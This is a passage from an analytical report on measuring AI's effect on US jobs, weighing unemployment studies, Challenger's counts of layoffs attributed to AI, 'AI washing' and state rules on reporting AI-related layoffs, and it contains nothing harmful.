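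| Unemployment rate in more exposed occupations, relative to others (Meng and Chen) | November 2022 to January 2026 | +0.21 points | −0.15 to +0.58 points |
| Unemployment rate of the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed (Eckhardt and Goldschlag) | 2022 to early 2025 | −0.64 points | Not stated |
| Job adverts, per 10 points more AI use (Hartley and colleagues) | To February 2025 | −2.7% | −8% to +3% |
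| Monthly rate of moving from a job into unemployment, per 10 points more AI use (Hartley and colleagues) | To November 2025 | +0.14 points | −0.10 to +0.37 points |

In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. They found no increase in workers leaving the labour force or moving into less exposed occupations. They repeated the analysis with five exposure measures. Two of these, which use language models to rate tasks, show unemployment rising by 0.2 and 0.3 points more among exposed workers.

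Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data end in early 2025, when the workers most exposed to AI had been doing much better than the least exposed. With the same calculation extended into 2026, SIEPR reports nearly equal increases for the two groups, so most of that advantage had gone about a year later. AI may not be the reason, but describing both results as "no difference" hides a change in the direction that an effect of AI would produce.

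The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of job losses, because few people stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs lead to a spell of unemployment and that 45 percent of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. If AI had removed jobs at a steady rate since November 2022, only about 3 people would be unemployed in an average month for every 100 jobs lost so far. A 5 percent loss of jobs in exposed occupations would raise the unemployment rate among their workers by about 0.14 percentage points, which is well inside the range in the table.

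Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compare workers' fears with what has happened to them. In their survey, the average American worker estimated a 20 percent chance of losing a job to AI within two years. To test whether such losses have begun, they predict each occupation's AI use from its exposure score. They do not use actual adoption because firms in difficulty may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI appear to cause cuts that would have happened anyway.

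None of their main estimates differs significantly from zero, and they conclude that the data rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. The ranges around the estimates are too wide to support that conclusion. At the top of the range, each 10 points of additional AI use raises the monthly rate of job loss by 0.37 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 1.1 percent. If 30 percent of unemployed people find work each month, that would raise the unemployment rate from about 3.5 to 4.7 percent. An occupation with 25 points more AI use than another would have an extra risk of job loss of about 0.9 points a month, or about 20 percent over two years. The central estimate is much lower, so the fears are probably exaggerated, but these data alone do not rule them out.

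One of Hartley and colleagues' checks does find an effect. When they replace their exposure score with one that Anthropic built largely from records of how people use Claude, job adverts fall by a statistically significant 11 percent for each 10 points of additional AI use. They distrust this result for the same reason that they avoid using actual adoption. Their objection is fair, but the score they prefer rates what language models could do, so it may miss where firms have put them to work. Their advert data also end in February 2025, so they don't cover the much more capable systems that firms have used since.

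### What better data on AI use would change

Yin and Ogut (2026) show how much an estimate can depend on the source of the usage data. Several exposure scores come from people's conversations with a particular chatbot, whose users are not a representative sample of workers. When Yin and Ogut changed only the platform that supplied the records in an employment study, the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Records from one company's consumer and business products gave effects of opposite sign. Reweighting the records to match the actual workforce shrank the estimates by 42 to 93 percent.

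Meng and Chen recommend that trackers publish the hours people spend using AI in each occupation, measured for the same population as the employment figures. This could change what existing employment data can rule out. If workers in exposed occupations used AI for 30 percent of their hours and other workers for 2 percent, full conversion would cut employment in the exposed group by about 10 percent, and a range ending at −5 percent would exclude anything more than half of that effect. If the shares were 6 and 3 percent, full conversion would cut employment by only about 1 percent, and the same range would not exclude even that.

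The test should also become easier as AI use grows. The share of hours people spend with AI rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026, and the expected gap under full conversion rises with it. Records of when each firm began using AI would help too. The Danish survey does not record the month a worker or workplace started using AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard date everyone's exposure from ChatGPT's release.

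Surveys of workers' time are seriously limited because they cover only the AI that respondents use themselves. At the invented household goods firm, the AI system answers most enquiries without any staff involvement. A survey of the remaining employees would show no hours of AI use and no time saved, even though the system had taken over the work of 100 people.

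## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The managers of the household goods firm decided to cut the 100 support jobs, so they know what a survey of their remaining staff would miss. Asking employers therefore looks like the most direct way to count jobs lost to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps laid-off people find new work, has kept such a count since 2023. The count relies on the reasons employers give, and employers may be wrong about the cause of a layoff or prefer one explanation to another.

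### What the Challenger count contains

Each month the company adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. The reasons include restructuring, closures, market and economic conditions, tariffs and AI. The totals count planned cuts, which can take years to carry out.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), which is Challenger's own summary. They attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives Challenger's total for cuts attributed to AI as 142,393 for the year so far.

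| | November 2026 | January–November 2026 | January–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 75,321 | 692,510 | 1,170,821 |
| Attributed to AI | 20,992 | 142,393 | 54,694 |
| Attributed to other causes | 54,329 | 550,117 | 1,116,127 |
| AI's share | 28% | 21% | 5% |

The AI figures agree with earlier reports from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The company's *Challenger Report* (2025) counted 71,683 layoffs attributed to AI from 2023 to November 2025, and December added 142. Adding this year's 142,393 gives 214,218, the running total that 中财网 reports.

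These numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers, there were roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month of 2025. The AI cuts announced in November 2026 equal about 1.2 percent of that, and the average for the year so far, about 13,000 a month, is less than 1 percent. The comparison is loose because the official survey covers small employers and completed layoffs, while the Challenger count consists mostly of plans large enough to attract notice.

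A few large plans can account for most of the cuts announced in a month. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, a rise too large to come from four weeks of improvement in AI. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and 中财网 reports that it will do so through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, against 2,304 a year earlier. In Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced cuts rose from 1,380 to 15,790. The company's plan probably explains most of both increases and much of the AI figure. If the plan covers 15,000 jobs, all of them are counted in November 2026, although cuts spread evenly to the end of 2030 would come to only about 300 a month.

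### A rising share of a falling total

Announced cuts from all causes were 41 percent lower than in the first 11 months of 2025. More than half of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 percent. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, had accounted for 293,753 cuts by November 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025). Retail and warehousing, where cuts each fell by 77 percent, accounted for most of the rest.

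Because other cuts fell so much, AI's share of cuts would have risen from 5 to 9 percent even if employers had attributed the same number to AI in 2026 as in 2025 (54,694). Cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160 percent, but that could reflect more displacement, a greater willingness to mention AI, or both.

Neither the share nor the total measures the net employment effect, because a list of cuts leaves out the jobs that AI created or saved. If all 142,393 attributed cuts were genuine, but AI also prevented 200,000 other cuts this year by lowering costs at struggling firms, it would have reduced total cuts by about 58,000. If AI instead prevented no cuts and also led firms to leave 200,000 posts empty, the loss would be about 342,000 jobs. The Challenger figures would be the same in both cases. The company also reports that hiring plans are up 36 percent for the year, but that does not show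 the net effect either, because nobody knows how many hires firms would have planned without AI.

### What "because of AI" can mean

Employers attribute layoffs to AI in several different situations. AI caused a particular job loss only if the job would have survived without it.

| Situation | Would the job have survived without AI? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Usually | The system handles the same volume of work, and the firm has not moved any of it to contractors |
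| Managers expect AI to do the work | Usually, at least for a time | The cut comes before the system is in use, and the firm may later rehire |
| The firm needs money to invest in AI | Often | Investment rises as payroll falls, and people still do the work of those who left |
| Customers use AI instead of the firm's product | Usually | Sales fall faster than at similar firms whose products AI cannot replace |
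| AI is a flattering label for another cause | No | Sales were already falling, the plan is older than the AI system, or the work has moved abroad |

Even when an AI system demonstrably does the work, the firm might have cut the job anyway, for instance because it already planned to move it abroad. An outsider would need the firm's earlier staffing plan to know whether it would have done so.

Jack Dorsey, founder of the payments company Block, gave the clearest public account of AI already doing the work. *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on layoff notices, quotes his statement explaining why he cut 40 percent of the staff. Dorsey wrote that profit was growing and that AI tools combined with smaller teams were "enabling a new way of working". He also described the change as accelerating, so some of the cut may reflect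 what he expected the tools to do next. Figures on work completed per employee before and after the cut would help show how much.

Plans that stretch to 2030, like Procter & Gamble's, must depend on expectations. Executives in the Atlanta Fed survey also expected most of AI's effect on headcount to come later. A job cut in anticipation of AI counts as an effect of AI even if the system never works, because the expectation would not exist without AI. But the effect may be short-lived. If the system disappoints and the firm rehires after a year, the loss then disappears from the net figure, although the people laid off may not get their jobs back.

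Layoffs made to pay for AI are not displacement in the task model's sense, since no task passes from a person to a machine. According to the committee's analysis, Oracle laid off 30,000 people, about 18 percent of its global workforce, in late March 2026 to fund AI infrastructure. Meta reportedly planned cuts both to offset infrastructure costs and to prepare for greater efficiency from AI-assisted workers. Without the race to build AI, these companies might have kept the staff, or they might have cut the same people and spent the money on share buybacks. The money also pays electricians, chip makers and others, but a count of layoffs leaves out the jobs created by building data centres.

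AI can also destroy jobs at a firm that does not use it. A website that sells homework help might lose its students to free chatbots and lay off half its staff. It could accurately attribute the layoffs to either AI or market conditions. The household goods firm's rival, which cut 50 jobs, would probably cite market conditions, since its managers saw only that customers were leaving. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions. Some of those cuts may have resulted from a competitor's use of AI, but nobody has counted how many.

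"AI washing" means using AI as an excuse for job cuts that have another cause, and it can be hard to tell from an honest explanation. Amazon announced 16,000 layoffs in January 2026, its second large round in three months, and said that it needed to make decisions faster. The committee lists these among the layoffs that technology companies have increasingly linked to AI, although the reason it reports from Amazon does not mention AI. Counting them as caused by AI therefore requires guessing what Amazon meant.

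### When either cause would have been enough

Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then adopted AI, so overhiring and AI may both be reasons to cut the same job. Suppose a software company would cut 60 jobs to correct its overhiring even if it had not adopted AI, and 80 jobs because of AI even if it had not overhired. Fifty jobs are on both lists, so it cuts 90 in all.

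| Posts | Number | Cut without AI? | Cut without overhiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus from overhiring only | 10 | Yes | No |
| Surplus, and AI can do the work | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| AI can do the work only | 30 | No | Yes |

The company cut 90 posts. It would have cut 60 without AI, so AI's effect on employment is a loss of 30 jobs. It would have cut 80 without the overhiring, so the effect of overhiring is a loss of 10. The two effects add up to only 40 because either cause alone would have led the company to cut the other 50 posts. The chief executive could truthfully say that AI played a part in 80 cuts, or that it alone explains 30, but could not truthfully attribute all 90 to AI.

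Courts face a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Judges often hold both fire-setters responsible, because otherwise neither would have to pay. That rule is reasonable for assigning blame but wrong for measuring a net employment effect, which is the difference between the number of jobs that exist with AI and the number that would exist without it.

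The number of missing jobs attributable to AI can depend on when they are counted. If the company would have taken two years to correct its overhiring but AI let it do so at once, AI accounts for up to 80 missing jobs after one year and 30 after two. This overlap between AI and overhiring is probably common in technology, which has announced 26 percent of all cuts in 2026, and rarer in insurance and consumer goods, where the pandemic hiring boom was smaller.

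### Reasons to name AI and reasons to avoid it

Attributing layoffs to AI can please investors because it lets a firm present itself as modern and efficient, whereas blaming falling sales admits weakness. Dorsey's statement made this contrast explicit, beginning "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble".

The committee's analysis also cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the careers website Resume.org. It found that 55 percent of companies expected layoffs in 2026 and that 44 percent of those, about a quarter of all the companies, named AI as a top driver. But 59 percent admitted that they stressed AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This is direct evidence of AI washing, although it does not show how many layoffs had another cause, since a manager can emphasise AI to please investors and still be giving a real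 reason. Hiring managers also do not always write their company's announcements.

Naming AI can also anger staff, customers and politicians, and naming it in a notice to a state government brings an employer little benefit. New York's experience suggests that employers then leave AI out. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to the form that private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees there must file before large layoffs. Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) describes it as the first such question in the country. Employers tick the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review. Giella, writing in December 2026, also gives the first year's count as zero.

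A count of zero does not prove that employers concealed anything. If AI contributed to layoffs at 1 percent of companies, there is a one in five chance that none of 160 companies would have had reason to tick the box. At 5 percent, the chance is about one in 3,700. The Challenger data do not show which rate is closer, because they count jobs rather than companies, and a few large employers can account for most of the AI cuts. But the New York question also covers every other kind of automation, even when technology was only one of several causes. It is hard to believe that no machine or software contributed to any layoff at more than 160 companies.

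Caution probably explains some of the silence. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* observes that companies have celebrated handing customer service, sales and accounting work to AI, but that saying they replaced people with it could damage their reputations. The head of Onwards HR, which makes software for managing layoffs, also warned Bloomberg of "real reputational risk", as quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Confusion may also contribute. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the consultancy Guardian HR, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

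Employees blame AI for far more job losses than employers do. In the YouGov survey that Jeffrey Dixon commissioned, about 3 percent of American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In a workforce of about 160 million, that would be 4.8 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 cuts that employers have announced and attributed to AI. Some of these workers will have blamed AI because it was more comforting than blaming their own performance. Only about 38 of the 1,250 people surveyed said they had lost a job to AI, so a handful of careless answers would also inflate the estimate considerably. But even if nine in ten of these workers were wrong, the remaining 480,000 would be more than twice the employers' figure. Much of that difference could come from small firms, whose layoffs rarely make the news.

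### Losses that never become layoffs

Some people think that even an accurate count of layoffs would miss most of AI's effect on jobs, because an employer that needs fewer staff can wait for people to leave and not replace them. If 2 percent of a firm's staff leave each month, it can shrink by 10 percent in just over five months without dismissing anyone. This is easiest in work with high turnover, such as customer support, which AI can often do.

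The payroll data are consistent with this, since young people's employment in exposed occupations fell because employers hired less, not because separations became more frequent. State Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored a New York bill on AI reporting, is worried about these entry-level jobs. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), she warns that unchecked corporate use of AI could eliminate the first two thirds of the career pipeline.

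Layoff notices also have thresholds. In California an employer has to file one only if it lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more employees, or closes or relocates the site. A large firm could dismiss 45 people every month, or 540 a year, without meeting the state's definition of a mass layoff.

The undercounting argument is right about the direction of the error in layoff data but does not establish its size. Unfilled posts are harder to attribute to AI than layoffs, because a firm that freezes hiring often has no list of the people it would have recruited, and because weak sales, high interest rates and uncertainty about trade also leave posts empty. Researchers who count the posts left unfilled because of AI must also count those created because of it, or they will exaggerate the loss.

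### Reporting rules in the United States

Several states now require employers to report some AI-related layoffs, or have passed bills that would. Most of the rules build on Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) acts, which require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Whether technology contributed, and which |
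| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by June 2026, still unsigned in early September | Each year, jobs and hours lost and gained because of AI, and posts left unfilled |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | In layoff notices, whether AI or other technology is connected with the cuts |
| California SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in 2027 | In layoff notices, the jobs and tasks that AI replaces and the type of system |
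| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor |

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. On 4 September, New York legislators were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign their bill, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

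A change in wording widened the scope of California's law before it was enacted. The June 2026 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, applied only to layoffs that AI or other automation caused "in whole". The enacted version, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), also covers layoffs caused "in substantial part" by AI or other automation.

The hypothetical software company might report 30 cuts as caused wholly by AI under one version and 80 as caused substantially by it under the other. The enacted wording therefore suits a count of the layoffs in which AI was involved, but that count will exceed AI's effect on employment whenever another cause alone would have led to the same layoffs.

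Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that legislators also dropped a requirement for firms to notify the state when they permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI. Instead, the state's Employment Development Department must report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, and may recommend such a notice. For now, the law covers layoffs, the most visible losses, but not the halted hiring that critics of layoff data worry about most.

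Business groups opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents technology employers, told the Assembly committee that an earlier draft placed burdens on AI-related layoffs that did not apply to economically driven layoffs of the same size. That draft would also have given displaced workers first claim on other jobs at the company, a provision the enacted law does not include.

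The unequal burdens that prompted the objection could also distort the data. An employer that gives AI as a substantial cause must list the affected occupations, the tasks and the type of system, and put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. An employer that cites a restructuring has to do none of this, so when the cause is debatable, it is easier to leave AI out. The state will publish quarterly totals, and a low figure could mean either that AI caused few layoffs or that many employers left it out.

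The starting date is also unclear. Giella gives July 2027, but the enacted text sets no date, and most California laws without one take effect on 1 January.

### What a form would have to ask

A useful form would first require employers to name the work that AI changes. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast say a plan must do this. The form should also require employers to state when the system started doing that work and how much of it the system now handles. An employer that could give neither a date nor an amount would have shown that it was acting on an expectation of what AI would do. California's notice will cover the tasks and the type of system but not the date.

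The employer should then say how many of the posts it would have cut without AI, and support the answer with a budget or staffing plan from before the decision. The software company would report 90 cuts in total and 60 without AI, which puts AI's effect at 30. Estimates of what a firm would otherwise have done will never be exact, but a plan written before a layoff is better evidence than an explanation written afterward. Questions about work sent to contractors or abroad would expose some AI washing. A second form a year later, with a question about rehiring, would show which expectations had failed.

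Every employer in the sample should answer, including those that do not mention AI, or the results will cover only firms that chose to speak. Confidentiality would remove much of the reason to answer in ways that please investors or avoid bad publicity. Layoff notices cannot be confidential because their main purpose is to warn workers and local officials, so the most sensitive questions would be better asked in a government survey that publishes only totals.

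New York's unsigned bill comes closest to covering both job losses and gains. Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report staff displaced, hours cut and posts left unfilled because of AI, as well as new jobs and extra hours. The state would publish totals by industry, region and size of business.

Even complete and honest answers would not add up to the net employment effect. In the household goods example, the firm would report 100 jobs lost and 60 gained, and the AI supplier would report 30 gained, for a net loss of 10. The true net loss is 15, because the rival also lost 50 jobs and restaurants and shops gained 45. Those employers would not know that AI was the cause, so their answers would leave these changes out. The reported and true figures are close only because the omitted losses and gains nearly cancel out. If the firm failed to connect its warehouse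 hiring with its AI savings, the reported net loss would be 70.
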